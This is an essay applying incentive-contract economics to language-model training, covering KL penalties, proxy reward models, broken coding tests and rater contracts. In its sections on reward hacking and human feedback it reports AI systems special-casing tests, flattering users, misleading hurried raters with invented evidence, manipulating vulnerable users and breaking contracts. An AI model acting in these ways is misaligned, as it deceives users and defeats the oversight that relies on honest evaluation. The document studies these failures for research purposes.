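In both Baker's model and the multitask model, the firm should weaken the incentive. If a trainer gives an answer that passes its tests a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, that alone does not change which answer is best, because halving every reward keeps the answers in the same order. It may slow training, but GRPO removes that effect by dividing by the spread of the rewards. A smaller bonus changes the writer's behaviour because her cost of effort, γa², stays the same, whereas training has no such cost unless the trainer adds one.

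Many trainers do add one, in the form of a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They measure the departure by the KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, the divergence is the sum over all answers of

π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

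The divergence is 0 if the trained model and the reference model behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The goal of training is to maximise c times the average reward minus k times the divergence, where c is the scale of the reward and k is the weight of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities, in a few lines. Shifting a little probability towards an answer y with reward R(y) changes the objective at a rate of

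cR(y) − k(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1).

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the result. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals cR(y)/k plus a constant, and

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^((c/k)R(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that statistical physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution.

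Only the ratio c/k appears in the solution, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and halving both changes nothing. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) replaces the ratio with a single number, η, that multiplies the reward, much as Baker's β multiplies the proxy. As the penalty shrinks towards 0, the policy comes to give only the highest-scoring answers, whatever the scale of the reward.

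Suppose the reference model writes a muddled manual 70 per cent of the time and a clear one 29 per cent of the time. The remaining 1 per cent are strings of three-word sentences, which are useless but which the readability program loves. The program gives a muddled manual 0, a clear one 1 and a gamed one 2. The formula then gives:

| Ratio of reward to penalty | Muddled | Clear | Gamed | Average score |
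|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% | 1.83 |

The score keeps rising, but the share of clear manuals peaks at a ratio of about 2, so the advice to weaken the incentive also applies in this case. Baker's firm loses money because it has to compensate the worker for excessive effort, whereas the trainer gets fewer clear manuals because the probabilities add up to 1, and making gamed manuals more likely leaves less probability for clear ones. The trainer's problem is closer to that of Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, whose hours are limited.

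The advice fails if the grader gives good and bad work the same score. Suppose 29 per cent of a model's programs solve a task honestly, 1 per cent special-case the tests, and both kinds earn a reward of 1. The formula multiplies both shares by the same factor, so one in thirty passing programs is a cheat at every ratio. On a harder task, where 0.1 per cent of programs are honest solutions and 1 per cent special-case the tests, ten in eleven passing programs are cheats. Turning the reward down reduces cheats and honest solutions in the same proportion, so no intermediate strength is best. The trainer should reward the task strongly if the mixture is worth having, and otherwise should not reward it until the tests improve.

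The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and real training can depart from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines the effect of periodically replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. In theory, doing this for k rounds is equivalent to dividing the penalty by k. In experiments, the proxy reward matched the theory, but the true reward was significantly higher than with a smaller penalty and a fixed reference. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the ratio.

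### Experiments on the strength of the reward

Researchers cannot easily tell how much of a rising score is real, because they lack a measure of an answer's true quality. A common solution is to use a large, accurate "gold" reward model in place of people and train a weaker proxy on its judgements. Experiments of this kind in 2023 established that as the model moves away from the reference, true reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, then stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way.

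Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain was false. They trained small open models, with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families against proxy reward models built from the same families. Each run lasted 600 steps, with a penalty weight of 0.005. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models, and a separate set of language models checked it. From the gain in proxy score and the gain in gold score they calculated

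capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain),

so an index of 0 means that the whole improvement is real and 1 means that none of it is.

The final index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the two pairings that trained a Qwen model, and 0.61 and 0.66 for the two that trained a Llama model. In one run it rose from 0.07 after 50 steps to 0.39 at the end, because the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept climbing. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the gold score from collapsing. When they loosened the penalty to 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. These were single runs, and drops across the main runs ranged from 0 to 0.10, so the comparison is only suggestive.

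As with the mechanics at Sears, what the models learned depended on what each proxy rewarded too highly. Wang and colleagues asked the models about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. The Qwen proxy scored confident detail above an admission of uncertainty, and models trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. Models trained against the Llama proxy invented details in only 17 and 30 per cent of cases, but they also left 67 and 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

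In the same experiment, answers that went along with a user's mistaken suggestion earned about the same proxy reward as answers that did not, although their gold scores were much lower. As the formula would predict when proxy rewards are equal, training did not make this kind of flattery much more or less common.

A better measure justifies a stronger bonus in Baker's model, and there is now a similar rule for training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should move from its reference when the proxy has learned from M comparisons. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

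√(min{log M, K}),

where K is the divergence that the trainer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to buy a stronger incentive. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which supports only about 25 per cent more gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, but they picked the best of several answers, or reweighted answers by a formula like the one above, instead of using reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when they picked the best of 64 answers. The capture index fell from 0.42 with proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.17 with proxies trained on 80,000.

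Even so, no single distance from the reference model is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training three sizes of one model family without a reference penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at distances that did not immediately harm the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions. With a well-tuned penalty, training stayed stable.

The penalty also holds back useful learning. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on the words a model was most certain of. Scores on a coding benchmark were 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with a weight of 0.005. The model did worse with no penalty than with the smaller weight because its output became repetitive, so part of the benefit of a penalty is unrelated to preventing cheating on a faulty measure. *Training Foundation Models with a Single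 Algorithm* (2026) likewise found that the strongest of four penalties, 0.1, substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics.

A penalty does help when a grader is so unreliable that bad answers earn more on average than good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that training without a penalty then drives the model towards giving only bad answers, while any penalty, however small, leaves it giving a mix of good and bad ones.

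A trainer can check some samples with a better measure instead of weakening the reward on every sample. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random share of samples and added a fine for large gaps between the two. They kept the expected fine constant, so the fine was ten times as large when the chance of a check was 2 per cent as when it was 20 per cent. In standard economic theory, both should deter equally. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6 per cent of the time with no checks, 67.2 per cent with rare, severe checks and 71.4 per cent with frequent, mild ones. The rare fines made training erratic because they produced a few large, abrupt adjustments. A model also learns only from fines it incurs, whereas a human writer can respond to the threat of a large fine.

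Training data for code also contains wrong repairs that passed their tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran 873 recorded attempts at software repair from the training data of an open coding model. In 19.4 per cent of them, the repair passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the task description mentioned. The paper also cites evidence that models which learn reward hacking in production coding environments go on to misbehave more broadly.

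Audits like this one have to discover each hack before they can count it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting hacks in advance. In one design, the model works in a mock file system that contains a hidden solution file, and a program records whether the model uses that file. This makes one kind of cheating checkable, but a model that ignores the file may still find an unplanted shortcut.

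### Checks that reject good work

A proxy can also fail to reward successful work. In Baker's model, this happens on days when μ is near 0 and useful effort barely changes the proxy. In software, it happens when tests check for something the task didn't specify.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 repairs that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

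- In 35.5 per cent of the tasks the tests were too narrow, because they enforced details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name failed at once.
- In 18.8 per cent the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.
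- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16 per cent of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Yet three experts had already checked every task before the benchmark came out, to remove those with such faults.

Narrow tests fail some models more than others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. A trainer who used that test would be rewarding the model for remembering the original fix.

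A test that rejects honest solutions can do more harm as a reward than one that accepts them but also lets cheats through. Suppose again that 29 per cent of programs are honest solutions and 1 per cent are cheats, but that only the cheats pass. At a reward-to-penalty ratio of 5, the formula raises the share of cheats to 60 per cent and cuts the share of honest solutions to 12 per cent. A lower ratio limits the damage, but any ratio above 0 makes honest solutions less common than they were before training.

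OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the successor's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict. Others covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which human reviewers named as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Correcting one of these errors can introduce the other. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, language models wrote new tests to close loopholes, and 61.9 per cent of those tests rejected the correct fix.

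### Rewarding broader results

The firm could also look for a measure closer to what it wants. In Baker's example, the writer could pay the firm 0.063 in advance and then keep the full value of 1 whenever the manual succeeds. She would choose the ideal effort, because she would bear the full burden of her work and receive all the benefits. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose an equivalent for AI. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also receive rewards for the size of the network, its advertising revenue and its success in keeping employees, and a penalty for bad publicity. They mention a Google algorithm that tagged black people as gorillas. Nobody had written a rule against this, but it probably worsened all of those results because it offended widely shared values. Broad results can therefore convey information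 about values that the designer forgot to specify.

Several obstacles that stop firms from doing this matter less to a trainer. A writer may not have the money to pay in advance, but a model doesn't have to pay. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, notes that a manager's contribution often cannot be separated from the rest of the firm and sold. A group of workers can share the joint result instead, but *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites Holmström's 1982 finding that this weakens everyone's incentive. If ten writers with γ = 3 each receive a tenth of the value they jointly create, each makes a tenth of the ideal effort. A firm cannot pay each writer the whole value, because the payments would total ten times what the group created. A trainer can give each of ten models a reward equal to the whole joint value, because the rewards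 are only numbers and don't have to be funded from that value.

Noise is the harder problem, because a firm's share price carries almost no information about one junior employee, and advertising revenue carries even less about one photo tag. Suppose a better manual raises monthly sales by 1 unit, while sales vary from month to month by about 100 units for other reasons. The trainer would need about 80,000 months of sales for each version of the manual to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. A large online service can run that many comparisons in parallel for a small, frequent decision such as a tag, but not for a manual.

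Broad measures of results also leave things out. Heinz paid its managers on a whole division's earnings and Sears paid its mechanics on profits, both far broader measures than the number of brakes replaced. Both schemes rewarded short-run gains at the expense of long-run value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar pattern on social networks, where maximising clicks can damage users' long-term engagement. A trainer could wait for the long-term result, but the model would learn nothing from it until then.

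A firm can instead combine several narrow measures. Budde calculates the congruity of a set of measures, a number from 0 to 1 that shows how well the set matches what the principal values. Suppose that tidying sentences and testing instructions are equally valuable. A measure that responds only to tidying has a congruity of 0.5, so the best contract based on it achieves half of the ideal gain. A measure that responds to both, but twice as strongly to tidying, has a congruity of 0.9. Adding a measure of testing to either one raises congruity to 1.

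Budde's result also weakens Wang and Huang's claim that distortion is inevitable whenever there are more qualities than measures. A single measure can align the agent perfectly if it responds to every task in proportion to that task's value. Wang and Huang reach their conclusion by assuming that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight. That assumption is often reasonable for a test suite or a readability program, but it doesn't follow from having fewer scores than qualities.

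Perfect alignment requires the principal to know how much each task is worth and how strongly each measure responds to each task. In Budde's model, if none of the measures is redundant, every one must also be verifiable. If the firm can count short sentences but no court can establish whether the writer tested the instructions, a contract that rewards only short sentences achieves half of the ideal gain. Budde turns to discretionary rewards to recover the other half.

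## Paying by judgement: discretionary bonuses and human feedback

A firm that cannot prove in court whether a manual is clear can still promise a bonus based on its own judgement of the writer's performance. Economists call this judgement a subjective evaluation because no third party can confirm it. In a single transaction the promise is worthless, but when the two expect to go on working together, the firm loses the writer's future effort if it withholds a bonus she has earned. A relational contract is an agreement that both sides keep, without help from a court, because they value the continuing relationship.

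In the earlier example, the firm saved 500 by calling a clear manual muddled, and earned 400 on a clear manual if it paid the bonus. If it orders one manual a year and the writer never trusts it again after a denial, cheating costs it 400 a year from next year on. That loss is worth 400/r today at an annual discount rate of r, so the firm pays the bonus as long as 400/r is at least 500, which holds for any discount rate up to 80 per cent.

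### How large a bonus the worker can believe

Baker and colleagues add a bonus of this kind to their model, in which a success is worth 1 to the firm. The firm and the worker can both see whether the work succeeded, and the firm promises to pay b after a success. A worker who believes the promise chooses an effort of b/2γ, and the firm's expected profit per period, after it covers her effort and her outside wage w, is

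V(b) = b/2γ − b²/4γ − w.

After a success, the firm can refuse to pay and save b. The worker then never believes it again. Without a bonus she makes no effort, so the firm stops hiring her and loses V(b) in every later period. That loss is worth V(b)/r today, so the firm pays only if

V(b) ≥ rb.

A bonus that meets this condition is self-enforcing. With γ = 3 and w = 0.02, the figures from the previous section, the condition gives:

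| Discount rate per period | Largest credible bonus, up to 1 | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.063 |
| 7% | 0.89 | 0.062 |
| 8% | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| 10% | None | 0 |

A firm with a discount rate of 5 per cent can credibly promise a bonus equal to the full value of success, which gives the worker ideal incentives. If the rate is above about 8.5 per cent, no bonus of any size is credible. A smaller bonus reduces the firm's temptation to cheat, but it also reduces the profit that gives the firm a reason to keep its promise. At 10 per cent, a bonus of 0.5 is credible only if it produces a profit of at least 0.05 per period, but it produces 0.0425.

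These limits are much tighter than 80 per cent because success is rare in this model. Even at the ideal effort, the work succeeds only one time in six, so a bonus of 1 is about sixteen times the firm's average profit per period. In the example of the manual, the bonus is only slightly larger than the profit on one manual.

The discount rate r also includes the risk that the relationship will end. Baker and colleagues show that if a firm discounts the future at rate s and the relationship ends after each period with probability q, then r = (s + q)/(1 − q). With a rate of 3 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of ending, r is 8.4 per cent, only just low enough for any bonus to be credible. A better outside offer for the worker also makes bonuses less credible, because it leaves the firm less profit to lose. At r = 7 per cent, if her outside wage rises from 0.02 to 0.03, no bonus is credible.

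Baker and colleagues interpret events at IBM in the early 1990s as fitting the prediction that firms with worse prospects rely less on trust and more on measured results. IBM had an unwritten promise of lifetime employment, but the prospects of its mainframe business were worsening. It introduced "voluntary" early retirement, and some managers who received the offer suspected that a less generous one would follow if they refused. The company also began to assess its business units on revenue, profit and cash. These events are weak evidence for the prediction, however, because falling profits can force a firm to cut jobs whatever its employees believe about its promises.

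### When a proxy undermines trust

Suppose the firm with a discount rate of 8 per cent acquires a verifiable proxy, such as the readability score, with var μ = 1. It can now combine a bonus on its own judgement with a bonus on the proxy. This extra option cuts its profit in half:

| Proxy available | Bonus on judgement | Bonus on the proxy | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0 | 0.056 |
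| var μ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| var μ = 4 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.059 |

The proxy, a readability score, does harm because a firm that cheats can still use it. After breaking its promise, the firm can pay a bonus on the score alone, which a court will enforce, and earn 0.022 per period. If the firm kept the bonus on judgement at 0.69 and added the best bonus on the score, it would earn 0.059 per period while the worker trusted it. Cheating would therefore cost the firm about 0.038 per period, but the promise is credible only if cheating costs at least 0.056. The worker foresees this, so the firm has to cut the bonus on judgement to 0.08 to make its promise credible.

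With these numbers, the firm is worse off with a proxy whose var μ is between about 0.1 and 2.4 than with no proxy. A proxy below that range is accurate enough to replace judgement, while one above it is so inaccurate that a firm that cheats would gain little from relying on it afterwards.

Paying on the proxy can even help make the discretionary bonus credible. When var μ is 4, paying on the proxy alone loses money, so a firm that breaks its promise has to close the job. A small bonus on the proxy still adds a little to the firm's profit from keeping its promise, so it can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, neither bonus works alone, but the firm can combine a discretionary bonus of about 0.56 with a proxy bonus of about 0.09.

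Baker and colleagues give the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric as an example of this mutual support. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses came to about twice the firm's net income, so the firm had a strong incentive not to pay them. Baker and colleagues suggest that it paid them anyway because piece rates made the workers so productive that the firm would have lost even more by breaking their trust.

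Lincoln's piece rates were probably profitable by themselves, and in the basic model a profitable proxy weakens trust. But the piece rates also depended on Lincoln's promise to change them only after important technological innovations, not because workers had sped up. Workers who had lost their bonus would have had little reason to believe that promise, so the firm could not have counted on piece rates alone as a fallback.

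### An experiment with omitted terms

In *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014) tested in a laboratory whether people choose to rely on trust when they could use an enforceable contract. Each buyer dealt with one seller for a random number of rounds. The seller chose a quality from 1 to 15. Each unit of quality was worth 12 points to the buyer, and the seller's cost in points was half the square of the quality. Their combined gain was therefore largest at a quality of 12, which gave them 72 points to divide.

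In one version of the experiment, a computer could enforce any level of quality. In the other versions, it could enforce only a quality of 1 or 5, much as a court might recognise a defective product but not small differences between sound ones. Buyers could make the quality binding at no cost, or leave it to the seller and promise a bonus they were free not to pay.

| What the computer could enforce | Chance of another round | Share of offers with binding quality |
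|---|---|---|
| Any quality | 80% | 81% |
| Only 1 or 5 | 50% | 54% |
| Only 1 or 5 | 80% | 35% |

A binding quality of 5 gave the pair 47.5 points, while an unenforceable quality of 8 would give them 64 if each kept to the agreement. Many buyers accepted the risk, especially when they were likely to meet the same seller again. The average quality specified in discretionary contracts was 8.4 when the chance of another round was 80 per cent, and 7.2 when it was 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, discretionary contracts did no better than binding ones.

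Consistent with the reneging constraint, sellers also tended to reject offers with bonuses too large to be credible. On average they were right to do so, because buyers tended not to pay such bonuses.

These results support the claim that trust depends on the future. They are weaker evidence on whether an imperfect proxy destroys trust, because the experiment compared imperfect enforcement with perfect enforcement, and trust has nothing to add when a computer can enforce the best quality. Erkal and colleagues cite a more directly relevant 2011 experiment by Sloof and Sonnemans, which found that weaker explicit contracts can support stronger relational ones.

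### Judgements that the worker cannot confirm

The model so far assumes that the worker knows when she has succeeded, and therefore when the firm has cheated her. But often only the firm can judge whether she has succeeded. A writer who receives a poor review may not know whether her manual was unclear or the firm wanted to save money. She cannot simply stop trusting the firm whenever she receives a poor review, because honest firms give poor reviews too.

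*Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) derives the best contract for a single transaction of this type, and *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations* (Georgiadis) gives a short version of the argument. If the total the firm pays out depends on the review, the firm will give whichever review costs it least, whatever work it saw. It therefore tells the truth only if the total is the same after every review.

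But the writer needs a reason to work, so her pay must depend on the review. To meet both conditions, the firm must respond to a poor review by destroying part of the payment or giving it to an outsider.

The contract should do this only after the worst possible review, because that review is the strongest evidence of careless work. Take a firm that grades manuals as good, mediocre or dreadful, with these probabilities:

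| Writer's effort | Good | Mediocre | Dreadful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Careless | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Careful work costs the writer 300. If she loses money only for a dreadful manual, care reduces her risk of losing it by 50 percentage points, so a penalty of 600 is enough to offset that cost. A careful writer then loses 60 on average. If she also loses money for a mediocre manual, care reduces her risk by only 40 points, so the penalty has to be 750 and a careful writer loses 300 on average. Treating good and mediocre manuals alike is therefore cheaper. This is why, as MacLeod finds, pay is more compressed than it would be if a court could verify performance.

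A firm could recover the average loss of 60 by selling an outsider the right to receive the penalties. But the firm and the outsider could then agree that the firm will report dreadful work and split the 600. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, instead stresses that after a poor review, the firm and the writer would both rather share the money than give it away. If she expects this, the firm again has a reason to give a false review and she has less reason to work.

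Lang proposes random pay instead. Suppose the writer normally receives 1,000, but after the worst review she receives either 0 or 2,000 on the toss of a coin. The firm pays 1,000 on average either way, so if it does not mind risk, it gains nothing by lying. A cautious writer prefers the certain payment. If she values money by its square root, the gamble is worth the same to her as a certain 500. This penalizes her without anyone destroying money. Stock options can make pay uncertain in this way.

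Jonathan Levin's 2003 paper on relational contracts deals with private judgement in a continuing relationship. The firm pays a fixed wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, and ends the relationship if her performance falls below a threshold. If it can replace her at no cost, it neither gains nor loses by firing her, so it has no reason to misreport her performance. The threat of firing works because she would lose the extra wages. But the firm sometimes has to fire a good worker who had bad luck, and the value lost when the relationship ends serves the same purpose as the money that MacLeod's firm destroys. *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) derives a similar contract in a different way, using pass-or-fail reviews that each cover only the work since the last one.

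### What remains of these remedies in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also bases rewards on judgement, but the trainer saves nothing by giving a good answer a low score. The right-hand side of the condition V(b) ≥ rb, which represents the firm's temptation to keep the bonus, is therefore zero for a trainer. A reward of any size is "credible", and the trainer doesn't need patience or a reputation.

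The remedies of Levin and MacLeod therefore solve a problem that trainers do not have. A trainer saves no money by giving a low reward, so there is no money to destroy. Trainers can give slightly better answers slightly higher scores, without compressing the scale to keep themselves honest. Ending a training run after one very bad answer would only lose what the model could have learned from later answers.

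The crowding-out result fails for the same reason, since adding software tests to human feedback gives the trainer no new motive to falsify the feedback. Trainers can also use judgement to correct a faulty proxy more freely than firms can. Baker and colleagues consider a firm that learns afterwards how easy the proxy was to satisfy on a given day, a quantity they call μ. Ideally the firm would pay 1/μ for each success on the proxy, which is 0.5 when μ was 2 and 2 when μ was 0.5. But it is tempted to withhold the large bonuses it owes when μ was low. A trainer has no such temptation, and can reduce the weight of tests that turn out to be easy to game and increase the weight of tests that undervalue good work.

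The problem of a mistaken judge does carry over to AI training. In an extension of the model, Baker and colleagues let the supervisor's opinion be imperfect. Effort a produces a good review with probability εa, where ε varies from day to day as μ does for the readability score. The worker can exploit a supervisor's biases by doing what the supervisor likes instead of what helps the firm. If the worker could trust the firm to pay, the best bonus on the supervisor's opinion would therefore be 1/(1 + var ε). Without reneging, human feedback is in effect another proxy, so the arguments for limiting how hard a trainer optimises a proxy also apply to it.

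### Approval as a proxy for quality

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

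In this case too, a new measure crowded out an older one, but this happened through the way the scores were weighted and added, without any loss of trust. If a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 1.5 points higher on user ratings, its total is 0.25 points lower when the ratings have a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1, its total is 0.5 points higher. The trainer can correct this by changing the weight, but a firm whose proxy has undermined trust cannot restore that trust by deciding to use the proxy less.

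Some expert testers had also warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had recognised at least part of the fault, but nobody had turned their judgement into a score. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such qualitative concerns even when the measured results are good. It can use testers' judgement this way without making it checkable, because reviewing one release is far easier than grading every sample.

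Users may also approve of flattery after careful thought. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. More attentive raters would not correct this, because the ratings accurately reflect what users like.

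In other cases, raters want the right answer but fail to recognise it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, allowing three to ten minutes for each. They compared judgements of a model's answers before and after RLHF. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

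The trained model's arguments used invented or selective evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed the evaluators' own tests. Nobody had asked the model to deceive people, but answers that persuaded a hurried reader earned more reward, so training made them more common. Evaluators would probably have found some of these faults with more time, so the result partly reflects how long checking takes. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

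An average error rate can hide errors concentrated on particular people. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An inspector reading a few dozen randomly chosen conversations could easily have missed this. Because language models played the users, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it.

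Baker and colleagues suggest that a firm might use several evaluators, since a worker would find it harder to exploit the biases of all of them. The more the evaluators' errors differ, the more this helps. If five raters all miss a subtle bug because nobody has time to run the program, their unanimous approval is no more reliable than one rater's.

### Contracts with the raters

Many of the people whose comparisons produce the reward are paid to make them. The developer is then the principal in an ordinary contract, and the rater is an agent whose effort is also hard to verify. The developer can record how long a rater kept an answer open, but not whether she read it. When she prefers the wrong answer, the developer may not be able to tell carelessness from an honest mistake.

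The developer cannot solve this by paying raters according to the scores they give. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* explains the difficulty for a manager who assesses a worker on behalf of a firm's owner.

In this 2023 paper, if the owner paid the manager more for some reports than for others, the manager would submit the reports that paid her most. She does not bear the cost of the worker's wages and wants only to motivate effort, so she uses only the highest and lowest ratings, however many the owner provides. A person who rates a model's outputs also loses nothing by giving a high reward. But she has no stake in how well the model performs, so she may be more inclined to save time than to exaggerate.

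A developer can mix test questions with known answers into a rater's work and pay a bonus for each one she gets right. Suppose careful reading costs her an extra dollar of time per comparison and raises her accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent. If one comparison in ten is a test and she cannot tell which, the bonus must be at least 1/(0.1 × 0.25) = 40 dollars to make careful reading worthwhile. If she can recognise the tests, she can read those carefully and guess the rest. Known answers are also easiest to obtain for questions that a program could have graded, but developers need raters most for questions that a program cannot grade.

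The problem of denial also arises here, because a developer who promises raters extra pay for careful work can save money by calling good work careless. The condition V(b) ≥ rb applies to this promise. Baker and colleagues note that their result also holds for a firm that hires a new worker every period, if each worker learns how the firm treated the others. Temporary raters who can tell each other how they were treated therefore protect one another, while isolated raters have little reason to believe the promise.

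The remedies that were useless for the model do help with its raters. The developer can pay above the going rate, review work on a pass-or-fail basis and stop hiring those who fail, as in *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts*. It can also commit to a fixed total for a group of raters, so that it saves no money by giving one of them a low mark.

### Giving an AI agent a future to lose

Some developers now sell agents that keep a memory, an account and a list of tasks for weeks or months. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes managing such an agent through something like an employment relationship. The agent would earn computing credits for verified successes and gain wider permissions as its record improved. The operator would hold back some of the credits until a minimum number of reviews had taken place. An agent that cheated would then lose future resources.

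Su derives how much weight, δ, an agent must place on the next period before careful work becomes its best choice. If careless work is worth u_L to it per period and careful work u_H, the formula is

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

The proposed contract ends the bonuses after a verified failure, but the derivation overstates the effect of persistence because it assumes that careless work always ends them and careful work never does. In one example, a verified success earns 10 and the operator checks half of all outcomes. Careful work succeeds 70 per cent of the time and costs 1.5, while careless work succeeds 50 per cent of the time and costs nothing. Careless work is then worth 2.5 per period and careful work 2.0, so the formula requires a δ of only 0.2. But careful work sometimes fails a check, and careless work often passes or is not checked. Allowing for both raises the required δ to 0.8.

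The experiments provide no evidence that a stake in the future improves an agent's work. When Su removed the entire system of tenure and continuation from a simulation, the return on computing costs fell by 0.1 per cent. Su attributes this to the simulated bonuses, which were already large enough to make careful work worthwhile. In a separate test with real language models on 60 tasks, a prompt that told the model its bonus and continued employment depended on success changed the success rate from 90.0 to 86.7 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Success rose to 100 per cent when Su gave the more valuable tasks a stronger model and more computation, and allowed a second attempt at any failed task, but this improvement came from the added resources rather than from incentives.

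Other work treats the agent as the party likely to break its promises. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that current language-model agents violated contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the choice between preserving a reputation and cheating for an immediate gain. If a reputation will bring in business worth 100 but an agent can build an equally good one under a new name for 20, the agent loses only 20 by cheating. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so these agents may lack a reputation stable enough to support long-term cooperation. It instead studies written contracts, including contracts in code that a computer can evaluate, so the parties again rely on outcomes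 that something outside the relationship can check.

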